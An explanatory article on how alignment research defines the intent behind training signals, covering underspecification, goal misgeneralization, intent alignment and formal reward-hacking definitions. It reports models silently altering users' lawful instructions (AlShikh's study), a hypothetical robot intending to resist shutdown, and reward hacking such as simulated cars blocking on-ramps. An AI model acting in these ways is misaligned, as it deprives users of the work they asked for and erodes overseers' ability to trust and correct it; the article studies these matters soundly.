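# How alignment research defines and measures the intent behind a training signal

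## Why a label or reward does not say what its designer wanted

Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from a training signal, which consists of the labels, preferences or rewards that developers use to update a model. The signal covers a limited number of cases, but developers also want the system to behave well in all the other cases it will meet. The behaviour they want there is the intended generalization. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, need an account of the intended generalization to tell whether training succeeded. They have developed such accounts in work on intent alignment, reward hacking, goal misgeneralization and weak-to-strong generalization, and these four accounts differ in where they locate the intent.

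### Training signals and scores

A label is the correct answer for one input, such as "spam" for a particular email. A preference is a judgment that one output is better than another. A reward is a number that a system receives for what it does, such as a point for reaching the exit of a maze. Today's leading language models learn from all three. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) lists the usual stages. Developers first train a model on large amounts of text, where the next word serves as the label, and then fine-tune it on example answers. They then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model so that it collects more reward. Some of the reward comes from people's preferences between answers, and some from automatic checks on whether an answer is right.

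At every stage, somebody has to turn what the designers want into something a computer can calculate. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this task "specification". Describing which squares of an image contain a traffic light is fairly easy. But for many other tasks, precise mathematical language misses much of what the designers mean.

The effort produces a scoring function. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes training as a search through a family of functions f<sub>θ</sub>, where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. Training selects one function by its score s(f<sub>θ</sub>, D<sub>train</sub>), which compares candidates only on the training data.

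### Two rules with the same score

Suppose a delivery company wants a system that sends certain parcels to a gentle conveyor belt. For training, an employee labels 50 parcels "gentle" and 50 "ordinary". The gentle parcels all contain glass and carry a red sticker, and the ordinary ones have neither. The system receives an X-ray and a photograph of each parcel. It could learn to pick out either glass or stickers, and both rules would match all 100 labels.

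The company then installs the system at a second depot, where 100 new parcels arrive:

| Contents and marking | Parcels | Glass rule | Sticker rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass and sticker | 20 | Gentle | Gentle |
| Glass, no sticker | 30 | Gentle | Ordinary |
| Sticker, no glass | 10 | Ordinary | Gentle |
| Neither | 40 | Ordinary | Ordinary |

The two rules disagree on 40 of the 100 new parcels. If the company wanted to prevent breakage, the glass rule is right on all 100 and the sticker rule is right on 60. If the company instead sells gentle handling as a service, and the sticker shows who paid for it, those figures are reversed. The employee's labels fit both purposes equally well. This is called underdetermination, which means the training signal is compatible with several rules that give different answers on other parcels. Another 10,000 parcels like the first hundred would not help,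 because the two rules agree on all of them. Many other rules fit the labels too. There are 2<sup>100</sup> ways to assign 100 new parcels to two belts, and for each one, some rule produces it and also gets a perfect score in training.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe a more realistic case. A model learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model might learn to predict the engineer's verdict instead of whether the code is correct. The two predictions differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. They call this situation goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives U and Ũ if, on every training distribution, the same policies (rules for choosing actions) are optimal for both. They prove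 that if pursuing Ũ goes very badly by the standard of U in some other situation, training may produce an agent that pursues Ũ there. The proof assumes that the training method may return any agent that does optimally in training, so it shows that the bad outcome is possible, but not how often it happens.

Punishment has the same weakness. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, points out in *Reward Function Design* that a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught lying, because an overseer can only penalize the lies they detect.

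### When the cases change

The move to the second depot is a distribution shift, meaning that the cases a system handles in use differ in kind or proportion from those in its training data. Developers normally check a trained model on held-out examples, which they set aside from the same source as the training data. This check can detect a model that has merely memorized its examples, but it cannot show whether the model learned the glass rule or the sticker rule.

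In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally strong held-out performance. They showed that this happens with production-grade systems in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health-record analysis. When they varied arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which determines the program's chance decisions, the resulting models had equivalent held-out scores but behaved differently from one another in tests designed to probe them under other conditions.

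A different problem arises when the wrong model scores higher than the one the designer wants. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the label, so a network that ignored them would have scored worse. With underspecification, by contrast, the model the designer wants can score as well as any other, but training may still return a different one.

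In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built an extreme case. They fine-tuned a small language model on 1,500 transcripts featuring two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompt starts with the tag "Distribution: A" and refuses when it starts with "Distribution: B". "Bob" does the reverse. Afterward, the model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers, using only prompts with tag A. Accuracy under tag A rose from 0.40 to 0.63. On the same questions under tag B, it fell from 0.40 to zero, because the model now almost always answered as Alice.

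Training increases the sum Σ w<sub>i</sub>r<sub>i</sub>, where w<sub>i</sub> is the weight of character i in the mixture and r<sub>i</sub> is that character's average reward on the training prompts. Alice's refusals under tag B contribute nothing to this sum, so training does not discourage them. Because the researchers put both characters in the mixture themselves, the experiment does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary training. It does show that a model can improve at a task in training and still get worse at the same task elsewhere.

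### What breaks the tie

When several rules score equally well, which one is learned depends in practice largely on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to pick one fitting rule over another. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates this with points that lie on a straight line. A polynomial with many terms, f(x) = Σ w<sub>j</sub>x<sup>j</sup>, can pass through all the points in countless ways. Adding a penalty Σ γ<sup>j</sup>w<sub>j</sub><sup>2</sup>, with γ greater than 1, falls more heavily on the higher powers of x, so the learner will favor the straight line even though it can still represent every wiggly curve. Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias and argues that it works better than forbidding the complicated curves outright.

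*Solomonoff induction* (2026), a work on the theory of universal prediction, points out that every learning method, including deep neural networks, needs assumptions, and that one must always ask which kinds of data they suit. A preference for simple rules is a good assumption for points on a line but may be a poor one for the parcels, since a red sticker is probably easier to detect than glass.

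Brown and Young measured such a bias directly. They trained agents in small simulated mazes with a reward for reaching an object of a fixed colour and shape, for example a red cross. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, over 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs. A single score per object predicted which object an agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Shape tended to matter more than colour, in line with earlier findings about the type of image-processing network the agents used.

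The reward for reaching a red cross did not specify whether the agent should choose a blue cross or a red ring when there was no red cross. The agent's preference for the blue cross came from the network's bias. That preference would satisfy a designer who wanted the agent to seek crosses but not one who wanted it to seek red things.

### Three objectives and the gaps between them

Shah and colleagues describe such failures using three objectives from Ortega and colleagues (2018). The ideal objective describes the good behaviour that the designers have in mind. The design objective is the scoring function they actually use to build the system. The revealed objective is whatever best describes what the system then does. Shah and colleagues add that a system may have no unique revealed objective, since its behaviour can fit one goal in training and another in a test.

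They assign reward hacking, which they call specification gaming, to the gap between ideal and design, and goal misgeneralization to the gap between design and revealed. They do not place the other two bodies of work, but the same scheme has room for them:

| Body of work | Objectives it compares | A question about the parcels |
|---|---|---|
| Intent alignment | Ideal, and what the system is trying to do | Is the system trying to do what the company wants? |
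| Reward hacking | Ideal and design | If the reward counts complaints about breakage, does the system earn it by never delivering fragile parcels? |
| Goal misgeneralization | Design and revealed | If the labels stood for glass, did the system learn stickers? |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | All three: does the revealed objective come closer to the ideal than the design did? | If a careless trainee wrote the labels, does a more capable system learn the trainee's errors or the true contents? |

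The scheme is clear as long as the design objective has a definite value in every situation. It does when the score is a piece of code, as in the video game CoinRun, because anyone can run the code on a new case. An employee's 100 labels define values only for the parcels that were labelled. Richard Ngo, in *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), observes that when a new environment differs greatly from the training environment, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the original reward to it, which blurs the line between a wrong reward and a wrongly generalized goal. In the parcel case, suppose the company wanted to protect glass and the system sorts by sticker. The same parcels, labels and behaviour then fit two descriptions. Either the labels meant "contains glass" and the system misgeneralized, or they meant "has a sticker" and the company trained it on the wrong thing.

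Shah and colleagues could not decide whether InstructGPT showed goal misgeneralization when it gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store, because they did not know whether its labellers had preferred such answers. OpenAI had tuned this language model on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. The model might have learned to be informative on innocent questions and then done the same on harmful ones, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the labellers to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the labellers had been split.

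### What "the intent" may refer to

Part of the problem is that "the intent" can mean the designer's state of mind, a judgement the designer would give, a rule for the task, or a desired outcome. These often coincide, but they can differ. Suppose a violin in a padded case arrives at the second depot. The manager who ordered the system was thinking of glassware and has never considered musical instruments, so she has no view on where it should go. If somebody showed her the violin, she would probably say "gentle belt". The company handbook lists only glass and ceramics, so under its rule the violin is an ordinary parcel. If the desired outcome is that goods arrive unbroken, either belt will do, because the case protects the violin.

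Writers on alignment switch between these four senses of intent, usually without harm, because all four agree in their examples. Byrnes defines a misspecified reward as one given for behaviour contrary to what the programmer "was going for". He acknowledges that people's intentions can be confused or self-contradictory, but sets those cases aside in favour of clear ones, such as an AI that waits for an opportunity to murder its users. That is reasonable if the aim is to show that a problem exists, but a researcher who wants to report how often a model does what its designers intended must also judge the unclear cases.

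Those verdicts come from a reference standard, which is whatever a study uses to decide what was intended. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) builds this standard into a suite of small test environments for reinforcement learning. Each environment has a reward function that the agent receives and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that represents what the researchers wanted. If the two functions match and the agent still does badly, the paper classes the failure as a robustness problem. It is a specification problem if the functions differ. The intent is clear in these environments because the researchers wrote both functions themselves. Studies of language models have to rely on expert labels, hidden tests or a judge's opinion, each of which can be wrong about the intent in its own way.

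### Three kinds of definition

The definitions in this literature also rest on different kinds of facts, so they differ in what someone must already know to apply them.

Under a behavioural definition, a model succeeds or fails according to its outputs in some set of situations. In Ngo's simplest scheme, a trained system placed in a new environment may act incompetently, act competently and desirably, act undesirably while earning high reward, or act undesirably while earning low reward. The last two are his behavioural versions of reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization, respectively. Applying the scheme requires choosing the environment, extending the original reward to it, and knowing which behaviour is desirable. The choice of environment matters because the glass rule and the sticker rule would both pass a test that used only parcels from the first depot.

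Under a representational definition, success or failure depends on which internal concept or computation produces the outputs. Ngo also offers a definition of this type. He defines a system's goals as internal representations of features of outcomes that correlate strongly with the system's own estimates of how good those outcomes are, and he calls a system misaligned if its final goals correlate poorly with human preferences. Researchers could in principle use such a definition to distinguish the two parcel rules at the first depot before any disputed parcel turned up, by checking whether the system responds to the glass or to the sticker. They would need a reliable method for reading the network, and they would also need to know the human preferences, which they cannot learn by looking inside the network.

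Under a counterfactual definition, the intent is what someone would have said or chosen in circumstances that did not occur. This can provide the standard that the other two kinds of definition lack, and researchers can combine it with either. For the 40 disputed parcels, the intended belt would be the one the manager would have named if somebody had asked her. But she might name one belt after seeing the photograph and another after seeing the X-ray, or change her mind on learning what gentle handling costs. The definition gives no answer until somebody decides whom to ask, what to show them, and how long they get to think.

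## Intent alignment: trying to do what the operator wants

Research on intent alignment defines intent as what a person wants. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a later interview with Daniel Filan, he called this property intent alignment. His model for it is a human assistant who tries their hardest to do what H wants. The definition covers getting a system to try to do the right thing, but not working out which thing is right.

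Christiano calls his definition "extremely imprecise" and expects a sharper concept lies behind it. The first gap is that H, the operator, stands for one person, but most systems serve several. At the delivery company, H could be the manager who ordered the sorting system, the employee who labelled the parcels, or a customer. If the customer wants a parcel to travel on the faster belt and the manager wants it on the gentle one, nobody can say whether the system is aligned without first choosing which of them is H. In the interview with Filan, Christiano moved from what "you" want to what "we" want to the interests of humanity within a few sentences. The shift didn't matter there because his example was a system that wants paperclips, which nearly everybody would oppose.

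### Apples and oranges

In Christiano's main example, A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the store to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Whether A is trying to do what H wants depends on how one reads "what H wants", and philosophers distinguish two readings. On the *de re* reading ("about the thing"), the phrase stands for what H in fact wants, which is oranges. A is not trying to get oranges, so A is not aligned. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), the phrase describes A's aim as A conceives it. A aims to do whatever H wants but has a false belief about what that is, so A is aligned. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading.

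Christiano uses "aligned" to describe only an assistant's motives, so an aligned system can still make many mistakes. It may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or fail to realize that the operator would mind the side effect. It may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Knowing more would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. When it decides whether to ask the operator "apples or oranges?", it weighs how much the choice matters, how sure it is, and how annoying the operator would find the question, and it can misjudge any of these.

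He considers the *de re* reading defensible, but allows mistakes because he thinks that reading would bring in problems that are much less urgent and probably need different techniques. Critics reply that some of the excluded problems are urgent too. A well-meaning system could give people new powers faster than their moral judgement can adapt, or persuade them with bad arguments that it sincerely believes.

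The *de dicto* reading also makes alignment harder to observe. A second shopper might have been trained to aim at filling H's kitchen with apples. Both shoppers would come home with the same bag, and the only difference is that the first would go back to the store on learning that H prefers oranges. In other cases, it is unclear whether a system has a false belief about what H wants or a different goal. A system might infer H's wants from H's behaviour using a poor theory of how people behave, arrive at a goal that has nothing to do with H, and pursue it skilfully. Observers could disagree about whether this is an honest mistake or misalignment.

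### What a label was for

Christiano's definition describes a relation between a system and a person, and does not mention labels, preferences or rewards. A system could therefore be aligned with H without learning from H's labels, or match all of them without being aligned. The sorting system that learned to look for red stickers is aligned but mistaken if it believes that the manager wants stickered parcels handled gently. If it simply responds to red, it is not trying to do anything for the manager. If the company wants to prevent breakage, both versions put the same 40 parcels on the wrong belt at the second depot. Christiano adds that for a system too limited to recognize or communicate with H, the question of whether it is aligned may have no meaning.

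An observer also cannot infer a system's motives from the objective that developers trained it on. Christiano points out that evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that humans are motivated to maximize it. His definition therefore does not refer to the objective a system was trained on.

Anyone who wants to know what a particular label was for must therefore also specify whose want it expressed, what kind of want it was, and how that want applies to unlabelled cases. H's choice of reward is evidence about this, but the definition contains no rule for interpreting that evidence. In practice, the learning method often settles the question. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives two examples. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, takes the person's choices as showing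 what they prefer. Other methods try to correct for the person's cognitive biases and infer what they would prefer without them.

### Four things H might want

Christiano considers "what H wants" even more problematic than "trying". Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several possible meanings of the phrase, and *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) lists them side by side in his wording. Four of them concern what a person says, means or chooses, and all four can differ for a single request.

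Suppose Maria tells a shopping assistant to order her usual coffee as cheaply as possible. The cheapest pack of that coffee is a 50-gram sample for £2. Maria is thinking of the one-kilogram bag, which costs £14 at the cheapest shop. But on her last five orders, she turned that shop down and paid £18 at one that delivers the next day. She doesn't know that the roaster sells the same beans under a supermarket label for £9.

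| What H wants | Gabriel's wording: the agent does... | The order | What an evaluator must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "what I instruct it to do" | Sample pack, £2 | The words Maria used |
| Intention | "what I intend it to do" | Usual bag, £14 | What she had in mind |
| Revealed preference | "what my behaviour reveals I prefer" | Next-day bag, £18 | Her past choices and the reasons for them |
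| Informed preference | "what I would want it to do if I were rational and informed" | Supermarket label, £9 | What she would choose if she knew about the label |

Suppose that a year earlier Maria had given the assistant a thumbs-up for a £14 bag. At that time no shop sold sample packs, the cheapest shop also delivered the next day, and the supermarket label did not exist. All four meanings of "what Maria wants" picked out the same bag, so her thumbs-up fits all of them. It is a training signal, but the assistant cannot tell from it which order she would want today.

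Each candidate has a weakness. Instructions can be followed too literally, as in Gabriel's example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Intentions avoid this problem but may not cover the case, since Maria may have had no view on delivery times, just as the manager had none on violins. Revealed preferences can be ambiguous, even though they look more objective because they come from a record of behaviour. Maria's five choices of the £18 shop could reflect a wish for speed or a dislike of the other shop, so the record is ambiguous in the same way as the parcel labels. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that people click on links that neither benefit them nor reflect their values. Informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if informed and rational, correct for such errors but require a standard of what counts as rational.

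Gabriel's list also includes a person's interests and moral values. He favours aligning AI with fair principles that combine these elements, since a person can want, or even benefit from, something they have no right to, such as stolen goods. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of what matters to someone but a poor target for alignment. The paper also distinguishes judging something to be good of its kind from preferring it all things considered. This distinction could explain part of the puzzle about InstructGPT's advice on stealing from a grocery store. A labeller might have rated the detailed answer as the better one and still have preferred that nobody receive it.

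### Whether a system is trying

An evaluator who has worked out what H wants must still find out whether the system is trying to do it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) formally defines what it means for an AI system to intend an outcome. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, someone who waters plants to make them grow would not bother if the plants were certain to grow anyway.

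The formal version uses a causal model, which specifies how the agent's decision affects other variables and how those affect the agent's utility U. It compares the agent's actual policy π with an alternative policy π′:

E<sub>π</sub>[ΣU] ≤ E<sub>π′</sub>[ΣU<sub>Y(π),W</sub>]

The left side is the utility the agent expects from π. The right side is the utility it would expect from π′ if, in the circumstances W, the variables in the set Y kept the values that π would have given them. The agent intends an outcome in particular circumstances if the outcome belongs to a set Y and the circumstances to a set W that together satisfy this condition, and no smaller Y or W would satisfy it.

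In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 100 to Bob, the garage is worth 40, and he does not care about the car. Burning the garage brings him 100 − 40 = 60, compared with 0 for leaving it alone. If he were certain to get the payment without a fire, leaving the garage alone would bring him 100, which is more than 60, so he intended to collect the payment. If the car were certain to be destroyed without a fire, leaving the garage alone would still bring him 0, which is less than 60, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew he would. The rule about smaller sets prevents the car from counting as intended just because it is in a set with the payment.

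All of this depends on the agent's own causal model, so an agent can intend something and fail. Christiano's shopper, for example, intends H to have what H wants but buys the wrong fruit. A network's causal model is hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which an observer guarantees the outcome in advance and watches whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always picks an optimal policy, whatever the observer changes, and switches policy only when the new one is strictly better.

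An experimenter could try this on the two shoppers by telling each that a neighbour has already brought H everything H wanted from the store. The shopper who serves H would stay at home, but the one who wants apples in the kitchen would still go. Both would stay at home if told instead that the neighbour had brought apples. The first message distinguishes the shoppers even if the experimenter doesn't know which fruit H prefers, provided they believe it and understand it as intended.

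With language models, that last condition can fail. Ward and colleagues tried the method on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This change is evidence that it had intended the user to get help. In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognized the instructions until the user named C-4, or that the name changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. The added sentence was supposed to guarantee one outcome,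 but it may also have changed the model's beliefs or goals.

Christiano's definition also assumes that a system has one set of motives. Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, doubts this after using recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In his view, the part of such a model that talks to the user seems to want to obey, but it does not control the part that writes code or prose. He compares the talking part to the German ambassador who sincerely reassured Moscow in 1941 while Berlin prepared to invade. If he is right, asking a model what it is trying to do would reveal little about the motives behind its work.

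### Help as a trade

A different objection is that a system may do what H wants only because it gets something in return. Suppose an AI cares only about paperclips and works for H to earn money to buy them. It is trying to do what H wants, so it meets Christiano's definition, just as a system that shares H's values does.

Ward and colleagues' account does not exclude the paperclip system either, because it counts the means to an end as intended. Their coffee-fetching robot also intends to resist being switched off, since it cannot fetch the coffee otherwise. Likewise, the paperclip system intends to satisfy H as a means to its wages. Their test can still tell the two systems apart if the observer guarantees a different outcome, namely the wages. If the wages would arrive whatever the system did, the paperclip system would stop working, while the system that shares H's values would carry on.

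People who think trade is good enough argue that humans cooperate under contracts and laws without sharing all their goals, and that seizing power is risky even for the strong. Their opponents doubt that a system far more capable than humans would need to trade with them. Trade matters for the intended generalization because a system that trades behaves well only while it is paid. If good work always earns a reward, there is no way to distinguish this system in training from one that would work unpaid. Research on models' internals examines a related contrast between intended and instrumental policies.

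### Intent in OpenAI's Model Spec

AI companies have to choose an H and a meaning of "wants" to write rules for their products. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the version of 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, beginning with "faithfulness to human intent". The company's reason, given in the announcement *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, was that models need good judgement in situations that their instructions do not address.

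The Spec has a chain of command rather than a single operator. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, which predates the October revision, describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one for models to pursue autonomously.

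The Spec treats instructions, conversations, memories and other context as evidence of intent, but does not give them equal weight. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German technology site, lists several rules. A model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and should not turn a one-time request into a lasting preference unless the user says so. Inferred preferences may never override an explicit instruction from the same or a higher level in the chain of command. When a request is unclear or an action costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays invoices automatically should check with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed.

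*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's passage on informed preferences, which warns against following instructions only literally and against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how users might respond to relevant information and may help them reflect, but must not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have made. For Maria's coffee, this suggests that the model should tell her about the supermarket label and either order the £14 bag or ask her first. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples offer little guidance on hard cases because several principles support the same answer. The Spec describes a goal that OpenAI acknowledges its deployed models do not fully meet.

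AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, measured how often current models substituted their own judgement for a lawful instruction. He gave 15 models 145 business tasks, such as drafting negotiated payment terms. A model failed if it weakened or altered what the user had asked for without saying so. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 failed 42.8% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 failed 29.7%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol failed 12.4%, and the 13 models other than the two Claudes averaged 5.8%. AlShikh scored the drafts against the instruction. To score them by informed preference, he would have had to find out whether each user would have accepted the change after seeing it and the reason for it. He also challenged the Claude models on 65 of the alterations, and in 75.4% of these cases the model admitted to substituting its own judgement. If Yudkowsky is right, however, these admissions are weak evidence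 of what the model was trying to do when it wrote the draft.

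## Reward hacking in theory: intent as a second reward function

Researchers can study reward hacking without asking what a system is trying to do. They write the designer's intent as a reward function, called the true reward, and compare it with the proxy reward, which developers use to train the system. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy reward in a way that scores poorly on the true reward. In a well-known case, a system playing a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. The proxy reward was the game's points, but the designers wanted the boat to race.

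Once both reward functions are written down, they can be compared mathematically. The expected return J(π) of a policy π is the total reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. Every policy therefore has a proxy return and a true return. A definition of reward hacking must then specify how bad the true return has to be, and for which policies.

### Hackable pairs

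Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Two reward functions R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub> are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies Π, if Π contains policies π and π′ such that

J<sub>1</sub>(π) < J<sub>1</sub>(π′) and J<sub>2</sub>(π) > J<sub>2</sub>(π′).

A proxy reward R<sub>1</sub> and a true reward R<sub>2</sub> are hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such switch exists, the pair is unhackable. A switch that leaves either return unchanged does not count as hacking, so a reward that gives every policy the same return, which Skalse and colleagues call trivial, is unhackable with any other. Two rewards that rank all policies in the same order, which they call equivalent, are also unhackable.

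Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is 1 for each clean room. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 0 for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, but less true reward (1 instead of 2), so the pair is hackable. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because the kitchen, the one room it doesn't reward, never adds more true reward than a room it does reward.

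That second result assumes that the robot either always cleans a room or never does. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten has a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.9. If it switches to always cleaning the attic and never cleaning the kitchen, its proxy return rises to 1 and its true return falls to 1.

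Skalse and colleagues proved that this always happens when Π contains all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose actions at random. In any environment with finitely many states and actions, two non-trivial reward functions are then unhackable only if they are equivalent. The reason is that return is linear in a policy's visit counts F<sup>π</sup>(s,a), which record how often the policy takes action a in state s:

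J(π) = Σ R(s,a) F<sup>π</sup>(s,a)

Each reward function therefore has a direction in the space of visit counts along which its return rises fastest. If the proxy and the true reward have different directions, some small change in the visit counts raises one return and lowers the other. When policies can randomize, small changes are possible in every direction the environment allows, so this change is always available. It is available even among policies with a nearly optimal proxy return, or among almost deterministic policies, because small changes in every direction are still possible within each set.

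With a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, small changes in policy are not available. Every reward function then has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Gradually altering the reward function until it is about to reverse the ranking of two policies produces such a partner, because the two policies then have equal returns and a tie does not count as a reversal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added the condition, missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. Some but not all infinite sets of policies also allow such partners.

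Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict." It treats both directions of disagreement between the proxy and true rewards alike. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would earn little proxy reward and a great deal of true reward. The possibility of such a policy makes the pair hackable, although no robot would come across it while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy may also never lead to hacking in practice. Skalse and colleagues therefore conclude only that developers should use learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and check the policy before deploying it, not that they should give up learned rewards.

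*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses a looser test, under which reward hacking occurs when the proxy greatly overestimates the true reward for some action in some state. This test depends on the units of the two rewards. In a task of fixed length, adding 100 to every proxy reward would make almost any proxy fail the test, even though it would not change how the proxy ranks policies.

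### Doing worse than a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that a definition of reward hacking must also specify what makes something a proxy. Training a system on the opposite of the true reward would lower the true return, but few people would call that hacking, because the opposite was never a reasonable stand-in. In their view, designers pick a proxy because it tracks what they want under the behaviour they have in mind. *Correlated Proxies* represents that behaviour by a reference policy π<sub>ref</sub>, such as ordinary human driving.

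A proxy R̃ is r-correlated with the true reward R if

E[ (R̃(s,a) − J(π<sub>ref</sub>,R̃))/σ<sub>R̃</sub> × (R(s,a) − J(π<sub>ref</sub>,R))/σ<sub>R</sub> ] = r, with r > 0.

The average is over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, J here is the average reward per step, and the σ's are the standard deviations of the two rewards. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimized for such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy: J(π,R) < J(π<sub>ref</sub>,R).

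One test case from Laidlaw and colleagues is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is shorter total commuting time. Under normal driving, the two are correlated. But cars trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic flowing freely while other drivers waited to join. The true return fell from about −2,300 under the reference policy to about −57,400. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy, insulin dosing and tomato watering, and in a language model trained on human preferences. In each case, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimizing it left the true return below that policy's.

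### One case, two verdicts

Suppose the delivery company wants parcels to arrive undamaged but trains its sorting system on customer ratings. Its staff currently sort by hand, which serves as the reference policy. Training could produce either policy A or policy B:

| Policy | True return (undamaged parcels) | Proxy return (ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by hand | 5 | 4 |
| A | 10 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 9 |

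The pair of rewards is hackable because switching from A to B raises the proxy return from 8 to 9 and lowers the true return from 10 to 6. Optimizing the proxy leads to B, but B is not reward hacking by the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, because its true return of 6 is higher than the 5 that the staff achieve.

This verdict assumes that the proxy correlates with the true reward under hand sorting. We can't confirm this from the returns in the table, because they are totals for whole policies. The company would have to check whether, among hand-sorted parcels, undamaged ones tend to get higher ratings.

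Hackability does not reflect that the company is better off with B than with its staff. The comparison with the staff omits a loss that many engineers would call hacking. If training reaches A first and then continues to B, the true return rises from 5 to 10 and then falls to 6 while the ratings keep improving. The result of this comparison also depends on the choice of reference policy. If the reference were the company's previous machine, with a true return of 7, B would count as hacking without any change in its behaviour.

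The definitions overlap. If a policy optimized for the proxy has a higher proxy return and a lower true return than the reference policy, those two policies are enough to make the pair of reward functions hackable. The definition from Laidlaw and colleagues thus covers the cases where optimization lowers the true return relative to a particular starting point.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that one reference policy provides no scale, so falling just below it counts the same as falling far below it. They use two reference values. The baseline value V<sup>∅</sup> is the expected true return if nobody deploys the system. The orthogonal value V<sup>⊥</sup> is the expected true return of a course of events that has nothing to do with the designer's preferences. A performance V is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

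V ≤ ηV<sup>⊥</sup> + (1 − η)V<sup>∅</sup>.

If the company's baseline value is 5 and its orthogonal value is 0, a return of 2.5 is 0.5-catastrophic, because the company loses half the value it would otherwise have. Policy B returns more than the baseline, so it does no harm on this measure, but it is still worse than A.

### Staying close to known behaviour

The correlation assumption makes it possible to prove something about a true reward that nobody can observe. Laidlaw and colleagues show that

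(J(π,R) − J(π<sub>ref</sub>,R))/σ<sub>R</sub> ≥ (1/r) [ (J(π,R̃) − J(π<sub>ref</sub>,R̃))/σ<sub>R̃</sub> − √((1 − r²)χ²) ].

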